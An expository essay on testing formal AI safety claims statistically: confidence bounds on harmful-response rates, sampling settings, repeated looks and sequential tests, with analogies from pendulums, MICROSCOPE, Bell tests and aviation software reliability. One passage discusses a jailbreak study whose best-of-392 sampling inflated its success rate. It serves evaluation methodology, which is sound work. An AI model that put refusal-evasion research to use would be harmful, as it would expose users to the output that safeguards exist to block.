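# Checking formal safety specifications for AI systems against measured behaviour

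## What an exact safety claim says and what a test can show

A formal safety specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do, exact enough to be true or false. One example is "The autopilot never commands a bank of more than 30 degrees." "At most one response in a thousand is harmful" also qualifies once someone defines "response" and "harmful" exactly. Engineers write such statements for aircraft software, programs that publish statistics about private data, and lately large language models, which produce text by repeatedly drawing a token from a probability distribution. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

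An exact safety claim is usually easier to write than to check. A test is finite, and its result varies between runs and depends on how the tester chose the inputs and labelled the outputs. Tests can therefore refute an exact claim, or bound how far it might be from the truth, but they cannot confirm it exactly.

### Three forms of specification

The simplest exact safety claim is a "never" claim, which says that no possible run of the system contains a bad event. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) adapts this form to text, starting from a set of forbidden responses that also includes every continuation of each response in it. Nothing the model writes afterwards can therefore undo the harm. One observed violation refutes a "never" claim, but no number of clean runs can establish it, because the next run may contain a violation.

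The claim that a language model "never" responds harmfully is usually false, because training makes harmful responses rare without bringing their probability to exactly zero. The second form, "with probability at most p", allows for these rare failures. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such claims. One example is the claim that a response to a prompt from a harm-eliciting collection is safe with probability at least 0.99. A single harmful response doesn't refute this claim; a test would have to find more harmful responses than chance would plausibly produce if the claim were true.

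The form "for every input within distance r" comes from work on image classifiers, where researchers call it local robustness. Given a photograph of a stop sign and a way of measuring how far apart two images are, the claim is that every image within distance r of the photograph gets the same label. The claim contains no probabilities, so a single altered image that gets a different label refutes it, however unlikely that image is to occur by accident. Random sampling is therefore a weak test, because the claim concerns the worst image within that distance and a sample mostly contains ordinary ones. Chaudhary and colleagues class local robustness among "toy" specifications and argue that practical certificates for language models have to be statistical, because some failures are inevitable in an immense input space. That seems right for a chatbot, but small changes to one image are a reasonable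 concern for a camera in a car.

### Verification and validation

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. The moon had risen, and the radar was picking up signals reflected from it. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a mathematical proof that the station's program was correct would not have prevented the alarm. Such a proof compares the program with a specification, and people write both in terms of the same simplified model of the world. If that model leaves out the moon, the program can be proved correct and still raise a false alarm.

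Smith gives a smaller example. A programmer specifies a program that takes a number C and returns A and B with A × B = C, then writes it and proves that it meets the specification. The programmer gives it 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14. The proof contains no error, but the programmer forgot to rule out 1 in the specification. Even with that condition added, the specification still allows −1 and −14.

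Verification, in the narrow sense, means showing by proof or calculation that a model of a system satisfies a specification. Validation means checking against observation that the specification and the model fit the real system and its use. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) makes nearly the same distinction for computer simulations, where verification determines how accurately the code solves the equations and validation determines how accurately the equations represent the world for their intended use. NASA's guidance for systems engineers uses "verification" more broadly, to include tests and inspections that compare the product with its written requirements. It reserves "validation" for checking whether the product does its intended job in its intended environment.

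Validation is never as conclusive as a proof. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) calls it impossible for models of natural systems. A wrong model can produce a right prediction, so agreement between prediction and observation only partly confirms a model. The paper's conclusion depends on taking "validated" to mean "shown to be true". The National Research Council defines validation as a matter of degree and of purpose. Validation is possible under that definition, but agreement with observation still only partly confirms a model.

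In principle, one could verify a probability claim about a language model by calculation alone, by listing every possible response, labelling each one, and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of only 100 tokens, the list has 10^500 entries, so in practice the evidence for an upper limit on the rate of harmful responses usually has to come from sampling.

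### What a probability claim has to name

Suppose a developer claims that a language model gives at most 1 harmful response in 1,000, and a tester collects 3,000 responses to check. The claim is too incomplete to be true or false, because the rate of harmful responses does not depend on the model alone. Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that in red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, the measured rate also depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method.

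The sampling settings are the easiest to overlook. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt and got no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran four open models on 876 harmful requests, twenty times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds. Each response was labelled as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance, and for 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label differed between runs. Some labels changed even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Larsen attributes this to floating-point effects in the hardware and noise in the program that labelled the responses. The models are small (7 to 12 billion parameters), so the percentages may not hold for larger ones, but a safety claim still needs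 to state the sampling settings it covers.

The number of attempts that count as one trial matters at least as much. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method of getting round a model's refusals, against 31% for a rival method. The study used one response per request for the rival method, but for its own it sampled 392 and submitted the most promising one to the judge, the program that decides whether a response is harmful. If a request succeeds on 1% of single attempts, the probability that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 98%. At 1 in 1,000 per attempt, the probability is still about 32%, so a limit of one in a thousand per response is much weaker than the same limit per determined user.

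A complete version of the developer's claim might be that version 4.2 of the model, given requests drawn at random from last month's customer traffic and sampled once per request at temperature 0.7, produces a response that meets the company's written definition of harmful with probability at most 0.001. This specifies the model version, the input distribution (the probabilities with which different requests reach the system), the sampling settings and the scoring rule. It does not cover whether the judge applies the definition without error or how the model will behave on next month's traffic.

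### No failures in 3,000 responses

If a tester finds no harmful responses, the true rate of harmful responses may still be above zero. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this point about medical risks in 1983, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts. It is more useful to ask how high the true rate could be before finding no harmful responses would be surprising.

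Let p be the true probability that a response is harmful. If the trials are independent and p is the same for each, one response is harmless with probability 1 − p, and all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls as p rises. Pick 5% as the point at which a clean sheet counts as too improbable, set (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and solve:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound is a confidence bound computed from the binomial distribution without approximation. For zero failures in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0998%, just under the claimed limit of 0.1%, so the data support the claim.

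The rule of three is a shortcut to nearly the same answer. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Here that gives 3/3,000, or exactly 0.1%, so the exact formula is needed to show that the bound is below 0.1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, uses the same bound for false alarms in detecting machine-written text. It calculates that a test with no failures needs at least 2,995 trials to bring the bound below 0.1%. By comparison, AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520.

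The 95% means that, across many independent tests of fixed size, the bound will be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of them. It does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being safe enough. Calculating that chance would require assigning probabilities to the possible rates before the test, which this method does not do.

Trials are independent if the tester draws each request afresh from the same distribution and takes one response to each. Some requests can be more dangerous than others, and p is then the average rate over requests. Trials may not be independent if they share something, such as the same request. Suppose the tester had used 300 requests with ten responses each. In the extreme case, where a request produces either ten harmful responses or none, the test contains 300 independent trials, not 3,000. If no harmful responses appear, the upper bound is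 then 0.99%, ten times higher than it would be with 3,000 independent trials. Larsen's results suggest that the extreme case is not far-fetched, since 72 to 82% of requests got the same label in all twenty runs. Mandap and colleagues name subtler links, such as test items written by the same author or prompts derived from the same original. Rewording one request a hundred times is therefore an easy way to enlarge a test set, but it adds little evidence.

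### Supported, undecided, refuted

When some responses are harmful the same reasoning works from both sides. The upper bound is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would have probability 5%. The lower bound is the rate at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would have probability 5%. The claim is supported if the upper bound lies at or below the limit, refuted if the lower bound lies above it, and undecided otherwise. For a limit of 0.1% and 3,000 independent responses:

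| Harmful responses | Observed rate | 95% lower bound | 95% upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.0998% | supported |
| 1 | 0.033% | 0.002% | 0.158% | undecided |
| 6 | 0.200% | 0.087% | 0.394% | undecided |
| 7 | 0.233% | 0.110% | 0.438% | refuted |
| 8 | 0.267% | 0.133% | 0.481% | refuted |

The claim allows an average of three harmful responses in this test. Any count from one to six neither supports nor refutes it, which leaves a wide range of results undecided.

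A developer could truthfully say that testing did not refute the claim in the row with six, but that statement would be nearly worthless. Ten responses with no harm among them would not refute the claim either, and they would leave the upper bound at 26%. A tester can make refutation less likely by testing less, but needs data to support the claim.

So someone has to decide which side bears the burden of proof, and either choice can lead to errors. If the developer must show that the claim is supported, a 3,000-response test must contain no harmful responses, and a model at half the permitted rate passes only 22% of the time. If a critic must show that the claim is refuted, a test of a model at twice the permitted rate fails to do so about 61% of the time. More data makes this trade-off less severe. With 30,000 responses, a tester can accept up to 20 harmful ones and still declare support,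 and the model at half the permitted rate then passes about 92% of the time.

The decision has to come before the data because afterwards there is nearly always a choice that gives the wanted answer. Even the kind of bound can change the verdict. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between the two ends. For a clean run of 3,000, its upper end is 0.123%, which changes the verdict from supported to undecided. Both one-sided and two-sided bounds are valid, but it is wrong to choose between them after seeing the result. Quoting both bounds in the table as one interval gives 90% confidence, not 95%.

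### Looking more than once

The 5% error rate also assumes that the tester fixed the number of responses in advance and checked the results only once. If a model's true violation rate is exactly 0.1%, each 3,000-response test has about a 5% chance of finding no violations. A developer who repeats the test with fresh requests until one finds none has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of succeeding within ten attempts. Anyone who sees only that last test will compute the bound correctly but wrongly conclude that the true rate is below 0.1%.

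In a milder version, which looks like ordinary diligence, the tester finds one harmful response in 3,000, judges the result close, and collects 1,750 more responses. If these are all harmless, the tester reports that the test supports the claim, because one harmful response in 4,750 gives an upper bound just under 0.1%. But this plan gives the borderline model two chances to pass. It passes at the first look with probability 5.0% and at the second with a further 2.6%, so the error rate is 7.6%, although each calculation on its own has a nominal error rate of 5%. Further extensions would raise the error rate more.

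If the developer repairs the model between looks, the earlier responses came from an older version and do not count as test results for the repaired one. If the developer used the failed requests to make the repair, those requests are no longer an independent test of it.

Some statistical methods let a tester check the results after every response, but they require more responses. One works like a bet against the hypothesis that the model's true rate of harmful responses is 0.1% or more. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each response by a factor whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. For bets of this kind, Mandap and colleagues derive that the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks. The tester may therefore stop and declare the safety claim supported as soon as the stake reaches 20. One suitable bet multiplies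 the stake by 0.9998/0.999 after a harmless response and by 0.2 after a harmful one. If every response is harmless, the stake reaches 20 after 3,743 responses, compared with the 2,995 needed in a test of fixed length. Each harmful response adds about 2,011 harmless ones to the number needed.

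## How physics tests exact statements: the pendulum, free fall and Bell's inequality

Physicists often test exact statements with imperfect instruments, and they know in advance that some of the statements are false. The school formula for a pendulum is a familiar case. It gives the time for one full swing, there and back, as

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the length of the string and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The derivation assumes a weight of no size on a string of no mass, no air, and a swing so small that its width makes no difference. No real pendulum is like this. The formula is an idealisation, a deliberate simplification that makes a statement exact and, strictly, false of real things.

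### A predicted misfit

The derivation relies on the swings being small when it replaces sin θ with θ, the angle of the string from the vertical. The force pulling the weight back is proportional to sin θ, which is smaller than θ, so the real force is weaker than the approximation gives and a real swing takes longer than the formula predicts.

It is possible to do without the replacement. Conservation of energy gives the speed of the weight at every angle, and adding up the time it spends at each angle gives the exact period as an integral. As *Finding the period of a simple pendulum* (2018) sets out, this integral depends on the maximum angle as well as on L and g. If θ now stands for that maximum angle, in radians, the exact period is approximately

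T ≈ 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16)

At 20 degrees, θ is 0.349 radians and the correction is 0.76%, so a pendulum one metre long should take 2.021 seconds per swing instead of 2.006. If the swing stays at 20 degrees, the difference over 100 swings is 1.5 seconds, enough to measure with a stopwatch. At wide angles the correction needs further terms. *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum oscillating* gives the error of the school formula as above 0.1% for angles beyond 7 degrees and 15.3% at 90 degrees.

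An experimenter can therefore compare the measured difference from the formula with the predicted difference. If 100 swings take the predicted 1.5 seconds longer than the school formula gives, the result supports the theory behind the formula. If they take 4 seconds longer, something else is wrong. The other simplifications also have corrections, many of which the experimenter can calculate beforehand. A weight with a radius of 2 centimetres, for example, lengthens the period by only 0.008%.

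In *Galilean Idealization* (1985), the philosopher Ernan McMullin asked whether this practice gets in the way of finding the truth. He thought it need not, if physicists can put the omitted factors back and the theory determines how much difference each one makes. Multiplying a formula by 1.0076 after timing a pendulum will make it fit, but the fit is not evidence for anything, because the number was chosen to produce it. The correction θ²/16, by contrast, follows from the theory and contains no number that an experimenter could adjust.

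### Free fall in orbit

Physicists do not know of any error in the claim that all bodies fall alike. This claim, the weak equivalence principle, says that two bodies in the same gravitational field have the same acceleration whatever they consist of. The Eötvös ratio expresses any departure from it as the difference between the two accelerations divided by their average:

η = 2(a₁ − a₂)/(a₁ + a₂)

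The principle implies that η is exactly zero for every pair of materials. General relativity depends on the principle, but some proposed extensions of general relativity, including string theories, tend to contain very light particles whose forces would make η differ slightly from zero.

*MICROSCOPE mission* (Touboul, Métris and colleagues, 2022) reports the final result of a satellite experiment that set the tightest limit on η at the time. The satellite, launched in April 2016, carried two hollow cylinders, one of a platinum alloy and the other of a titanium alloy. One sat inside the other, so both fell around the Earth on nearly the same path. Electrostatic forces held the cylinders in position, and the instrument recorded how much force each one needed. If the two metals fell differently, the forces would differ. The satellite rotated, so the direction of the Earth's pull, as seen from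 inside, went full circle every 5 or 18 minutes, depending on the rate of spin. A real violation would make the difference in force rise and fall with exactly that period.

Most disturbances have different frequencies from a violation signal, but sunlight reflected from the Earth warmed the electronics at the same frequency, which made temperature the largest source of error. The team used onboard heaters to measure how much warming changed the readings, and tilted the satellite by 30 degrees for 32 days to let in as much reflected light as possible. Brief jolts, probably from crackling insulation, could also look like a violation. The team masked the data around each jolt, then checked that this would not have removed a real signal by adding artificial ones to the data and recovering them correctly. A second instrument held two cylinders of the same platinum alloy, for which η should be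 zero even if the principle is false. *Result of the MICROSCOPE Weak Equivalence Principle test* (2022), a companion paper, uses this pair to check the reliability of the main result.

For titanium and platinum, the final result was

η = (−1.5 ± 2.3 statistical ± 1.5 systematic) × 10^-15

and for the two platinum cylinders it was (0.0 ± 1.1 ± 2.3) × 10^-15. The statistical error is one standard deviation of the random noise, and it shrinks as data accumulate. The systematic error is an upper limit on effects that push the measurements in the same direction, and collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce it. A confidence bound on harmful responses covers only statistical error. If the judge misses one harmful response in five, that is a systematic error, and the bound takes no account of it.

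If the noise follows a normal distribution, the statistical error gives a 95% interval for η from −6.0 × 10^-15 to 3.0 × 10^-15. Adding the full systematic error at both ends widens it to −7.5 × 10^-15 to 4.5 × 10^-15. Zero lies in this range, but so do 10^-15 and 10^-17, and the data would have looked much the same if either were the true value. The experiment therefore limits how wrong the principle can be for these two alloys, but no experiment with a margin of error could prove that η is exactly zero.

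An experimental limit on violations of the equivalence principle is still useful. Loránd Eötvös tested the principle to 5 parts in 10^9 early in the twentieth century, and by 2010 others had reached 2 parts in 10^13. Each gain in precision could have revealed a violation too small for earlier tests to detect, whereas in psychology, as Paul Meehl complained, better measurement usually makes a theory's prediction easier to confirm. For an AI system, a specified upper limit on harmful responses is easier to support than an exact equality, because the whole confidence interval can lie below the limit.

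### An inequality for distant measurements

In 1964 John Bell proved that every local realist theory implies an inequality that experimenters can test. Local realism combines locality, meaning that no influence travels faster than light, with realism, meaning that physical properties have definite values before anyone measures them. The most common version of the inequality is CHSH, named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, who published it in 1969.

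The test uses two boxes far apart. In each trial, box A receives a random input, 0 or 1, and produces an output x, which is +1 or −1. Box B receives its own random input and produces an output y in the same way. Let E(a,b) be the average of x times y over the trials in which box A received a and box B received b. Then

S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1)

and the CHSH inequality says that S lies between −2 and 2.

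The proof is short. Under local realism, box A has a definite output for each possible input, x₀ and x₁, and neither depends on the input to box B. Box B likewise has y₀ and y₁. For any one trial,

x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ − x₁y₁ = x₀(y₀ + y₁) + x₁(y₀ − y₁)

Since y₀ and y₁ are either equal or opposite, one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The expression is therefore 2 or −2 in every trial, so its average must lie between −2 and 2. Each trial measures only one of the four products, but because the inputs are random, the trials used to average each product are a fair sample of all the trials.

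Quantum theory contradicts this. For entangled particles, which it describes by a single joint state, S can reach 2√2, or about 2.83.

Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, tested the inequality with two electrons in separate diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart in Delft. They ran 245 trials in 220 hours and found S = 2.42 ± 0.20, well short of the ideal value of 2.83. But they had measured the imperfections of their equipment beforehand and calculated from them that S should be 2.30 ± 0.07. As with the pendulum, they could compare the measured departure from the ideal value with a predicted one.

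Counting wins makes the strength of the evidence easier to see. A trial is a win if the outputs differ when both inputs are 1, or if they are equal for any other inputs. Local realism allows a win probability of at most 75%, and quantum theory allows about 85%. The Delft experiment had 196 wins in 245 trials, or 80%. If the true probability were 75%, the chance of at least 196 wins would be about 3.9%. This is the p-value, the probability of data at least this far from a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true, and Hensen and colleagues report it as 0.039. The calculation uses the binomial distribution, as does the test of 3,000 responses.

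### Closing the loopholes

Experiments had measured violations of Bell inequalities for decades before 2015, but each needed some extra assumption to count as evidence against local realism. These were auxiliary assumptions, which are claims about instruments, sampling or conditions that one needs to derive a testable prediction. Physicists call the gaps they leave loopholes.

One such assumption was that the particles the detectors caught were a fair sample of all the particles. Without it, a pair of ordinary boxes can fake a violation. Both boxes hold the same list of random bits, one for each trial. Box A outputs +1 when its input matches the bit on the list, and otherwise registers nothing. The list therefore gives box A's input in every recorded trial, and box B can use it to produce the winning output. Half the trials are missing, and the rest give S = 4. Hensen and colleagues did not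 need to assume fair sampling, because their equipment produced an output from both electrons in every trial. A third station between the two laboratories signalled when the electrons had become entangled, which happened a few times an hour. This signal determined which attempts counted as trials, independently of the inputs and outputs.

Another assumption was that the boxes could not communicate during a trial. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to travel between the Delft laboratories. Each side took at most 0.48 microseconds to choose an input and prepare the measurement, and the measurement took another 3.7 microseconds. Each side therefore finished before light could bring it the other side's input.

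The boxes might also respond to earlier trials, and allowing for this required a change in the statistics instead. The conventional analysis, which treats the trials as independent, gives a p-value of 0.019. An analysis that allows any dependence on past trials and some predictability in the random inputs gives 0.039, about twice as high.

*Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) reports a second run at Delft and notes that two groups had found violations with photons within three months of the first. In 2017 Rosenfeld and colleagues in Munich published a test with entangled atoms 398 metres apart. They found S = 2.221 ± 0.033, with a p-value below 3 × 10^-9. Their S was lower than the one from Delft, but the error was six times smaller, so the evidence against local realism was far stronger.

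At least one assumption of a Bell test, that the inputs are random, cannot be fully tested. Something in the distant past could have fixed both the inputs and the outputs, and no experiment can rule this out completely. Hensen and colleagues could exclude only theories in which the inputs were settled no more than 690 nanoseconds before the equipment recorded them. *Loophole-Free Bell Tests and the Falsification of Local Realism* (2018) therefore credits the 2015 experiments with closing the most significant loopholes that an experimenter can avoid. The list of loopholes may also be incomplete. *A Preparation Nonstationarity Loophole in Superconducting-Qubit Bell Tests* (2026) adds the possibility that the preparation of the particles changes during an experiment.

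### Which assumption failed

More than a century ago, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that experiments in physics never test a hypothesis alone. If a hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions together imply an observation that does not occur, at least one of them is false, but logic does not determine which. In the test of 3,000 responses, seven harmful ones refute the combination of the developer's claim and the assumptions that the trials are independent and the judge is accurate, so a developer can keep the claim by arguing that the judge is inaccurate.

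Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century, as Gillies (1995) recounts in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*. Uranus did not follow the orbit calculated from Newton's theory. Adams and Leverrier kept the theory, dropped the auxiliary assumption that there were no further planets, and calculated where another one would have to be. In 1846 observers found Neptune less than one degree from the predicted position. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory, by about 41 arcseconds per century, and Leverrier again proposed an unseen planet, but nobody found it. Einstein's general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory in 1915, gave 42.89 arcseconds, within the margin of error of the observed value. Mercury's discrepancy had looked like that of Uranus, but this time the theory was wrong rather than an auxiliary assumption.

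Some philosophers have read Duhem as claiming that one can always save a hypothesis by changing something else. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that this does not follow. The case of Mercury supports Joy, because Leverrier's proposal committed him to a planet that astronomers could look for. Duhem himself left the choice between hypothesis and auxiliary assumption to the "good sense" of scientists, but this gives little guidance when sensible scientists disagree. A better policy is to test the suspected auxiliary assumption separately. In some MICROSCOPE sessions the data contained a strong signal at the critical frequency, and removing the jolts weakened it. A sceptic might suspect the team of explaining away a violation, but the recovery of the artificial signals is a good answer, because it tested the masking without assuming anything about the true value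 of η.

People can also make a hypothesis impossible to refute by the way they define its terms. Édouard Le Roy argued that no experiment could contradict the law that freely falling bodies have constant acceleration, because a body whose acceleration varied would by definition not be falling freely. Duhem replied that "free fall" has an ordinary meaning as well as a theoretical one, and that physicists would have rejected the theory if the two did not roughly agree. Someone who blames air resistance for a discrepancy should add air resistance to the theory and compare the new prediction with the data. A developer who classed every harmful response as the result of "misuse", and therefore outside the specification, would be repeating Le Roy's argument.

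### When data refute a probability

Probability claims raise another difficulty, even if every auxiliary assumption is true. Karl Popper held that a scientific statement must be open to refutation, but he conceded that no finite set of observations strictly contradicts a claim about probability. If a model's true rate of harmful responses is 0.1%, the probability of 3,000 harmful responses in a row is 10^-9000, which is not zero. As a rule of method, Popper proposed that scientists neglect extreme improbabilities and treat a probability claim as refuted only when they can reproduce a deviation from it.

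A rule for testing probabilistic hypotheses cannot reject a hypothesis whenever something improbable happens. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times has only a 2.5% chance of landing heads exactly 500 times, yet no result agrees better with the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Gillies avoided this problem with a rule he developed from Popper's idea. Roughly, the results that count as refuting a hypothesis must have a low total probability, and each must be much less probable than the most probable result. Since 500 heads is the most probable result for a fair coin, it cannot refute the hypothesis.

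What counts as "low" is a matter of convention. The Delft result refutes local realism if the threshold is 5% but not if it is 1%, and physics gives no reason to prefer either. But the consequences of choosing a threshold don't depend on convention. If the auxiliary assumptions hold, a test with a 5% threshold wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

Popper also replied that the choice of threshold matters less as data accumulate. In a CHSH test with 245 trials, refuting local realism takes 80% wins at a threshold of 5% and about 88% at a threshold of one in a million. With 100,000 trials, it takes 75.23% and 75.65%. This is a good reply for physics experiments that can collect that much data, but it is less helpful for rare failures. In a test of 3,000 responses against a limit of 0.1%, refutation takes 7 harmful responses at the 5% threshold and 15 at one in a million.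 The choice of threshold still makes a large difference there, so the tester has to be able to defend it.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, puts less weight on the threshold than on a test's ability to find an error. In her account, data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one it would very probably have failed if it were false. Ten responses are not a severe test, because a model with twice the permitted rate of harmful responses would produce none in ten 98% of the time. It would produce none in 3,000 only 0.25% of the time.

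One set of data can test some claims severely and others hardly at all. The claim that η for titanium and platinum is smaller than 10^-14 has passed a severe test, because if η were 10^-14, MICROSCOPE would almost certainly have measured a value further from zero than it did. The same data hardly test the claim that η is exactly zero, since the result would have been the same if η were 10^-17.

A test's severity also depends on whether the equipment would have registered a failure. Experimenters can often check this directly, as the MICROSCOPE team did with its artificial signals. Someone testing a language model can do the same by mixing responses known to be harmful into the sample and counting how many the judge catches.

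## Flight software and driverless cars: demonstrating very small failure rates

A few thousand responses are enough to check a limit of 1 harmful response in 1,000. Aircraft engineers usually work to a far smaller limit for any failure that would destroy an airliner, a probability of about 10^-9, or one in a billion, per flight hour. Software that controls the rudder or engines can cause such a failure, and flight tests cannot come close to showing that it meets this limit.

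### One failure in a billion hours

The figure of 10^-9 per flight hour comes from accident statistics. When regulators set it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which gave a limit of 10^-7 per hour for all systems together. They then assumed, without a detailed count, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures. Dividing the limit equally among them gives 10^-9 per hour for each.

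Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, quote a verbal version of the rule from US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, which says that catastrophic failures must be "not anticipated to occur" in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Their example is a type with 400 aircraft, each making 300 flights a year for 30 years, or 3.6 million flights in all. If each flight lasts an hour, a failure with a probability of 10^-9 per hour has a 0.4% chance of ever occurring in the fleet. But if all 100 possible failures sit exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one occurs is about 30%, which is hard to reconcile with the guidance.

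If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, it has a probability of e^(−λt) of running for t hours without failure. The rule of three, with hours in place of responses, then gives the failure-free time needed for 95% confidence:

t = 2.996/λ

For λ = 10^-9, this is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of running one unit. A thousand units running in parallel would need about 340 years. Airline service would not provide enough hours either. Even if every flight lasted ten hours, the aircraft type in the example would log 36 million hours over its entire time in service, a little over 1% of the hours required.

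A failure rate for software describes uncertainty about which circumstances will trigger a fault and how often they will arise in flight, since nobody knows either beforehand. Some engineers object that such a rate makes no sense because programs do not wear out, and a program with a fault fails every time the triggering circumstances occur and never otherwise. They are right about how programs fail, but the circumstances are still uncertain.

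### Faster tests, repairs and voting

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined several ways to shorten the test and concluded that none was enough.

Running a program faster than real time shortens testing if the program is idle most of the time. For a program that receives one input an hour and takes a tenth of a second to process it, they calculated an expected wait of about 32 years for the first failure, at a failure probability limit of 10^-9 per ten-hour flight. But flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second. If each still takes a tenth of a second to process, running the program faster saves no time, and the expected wait is 1.14 million years.

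Developers also repair faults as they find them, which strictly means restarting the test each time. They can try to avoid this with reliability-growth models, which fit a curve to the whole history of failures and repairs and use it to estimate the latest version's failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One of the programs failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.077% after its sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair divides the failure probability by about four, so the program reaches the required 2.8 × 10^-15 per input after 23 repairs. But testers have to find the 23rd fault before they can repair it, and it would appear so rarely that this would take about 340,000 years. For each of the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates also rely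 on extending the curve far beyond the data, by eleven orders of magnitude for the first program.

The most promising method was redundancy. Three teams write the program separately from the same specification, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails on a given input with probability p, and the versions fail independently, then the probability that at least two fail together is

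P = 3p² − 2p³

If the versions fail independently and each fails on an input with probability p = 10^-6, the system's failure probability P is about 3 × 10^-12 per input, or about 10^-8 per hour at one input a second. Testers can support p = 10^-6 for each version with 3 million failure-free inputs, which takes 35 days at that speed, so assuming independence appears to make an impossible test easy. Without that assumption, the probability of a system failure in an hour could be anywhere between zero and about 1 in 100, according to Butler and Finelli.

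Engineers can reasonably assume that physical breakdowns are independent. They can put computers in separate cases with separate power supplies, so whatever damages one is unlikely to damage another. But programming faults come from human reasoning, and separate teams can misread a specification in the same way or find the same calculation difficult.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on fewer than 200 inputs. The actual number was so much higher that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers confirmed the result.

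This can happen even if the teams don't copy each other. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each version fails on a random tenth of them and on no others. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million. They would actually fail together on one in 10,000, because the same inputs are difficult for both.

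Knight and Leveson could detect the dependence because their programs failed fairly often. Butler and Finelli describe a case in which testing would probably miss it. Each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so assuming independence gives a system failure rate of about 3 × 10^-10 per hour, which is within the limit. But two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failures, and anyone who then assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Experiments can therefore refute independence when failures are common, but establishing it at the failure rates aircraft require would take the same impossibly long test. Butler and Finelli saw two alternatives, relaxing the limit enough to make it testable or no longer requiring experimental proof, and they disliked both.

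### What a clean record predicts

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used a Bayesian calculation to reach a conclusion similar to Butler and Finelli's. Unlike a confidence bound, this calculation gives a probability that the particular program will keep working. It starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before the test, and updates it using the test results.

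Suppose the prior treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t hours without failure, Bayes' theorem weights each rate λ in proportion to e^(−λt), because a program with a high rate would probably have failed by then. Averaging over the weighted rates gives

P(no failure in the next s hours) = t/(t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has even odds of running for another 1,000 without failure. To have a 90% chance of completing the fleet's 3.6 million flights without failure, the program would first need about 32 million failure-free flights.

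The 50% figure depends on the prior. A prior that favours low failure rates, with weights proportional to 1/√λ, raises it to 71%. But under either prior, a short test is not enough to predict a much longer period of safe operation, and the limit for aircraft requires such a prediction.

Littlewood and Strigini were responding to DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software that sets out how developers should write, review and test a program but does not require them to measure its failure rate. They thought good practice probably reduces faults, but that nobody had shown by how much. They still held this view when they looked back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), and complained that the industry had not even recorded how often a "proved" property of a program turned out to be false. They also explained that the lowest failure probability anyone can support depends on the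 system and on how much evidence people can collect about it. They rejected the common reading of their earlier paper that no one can support a probability below 10^-4 or 10^-5 per use.

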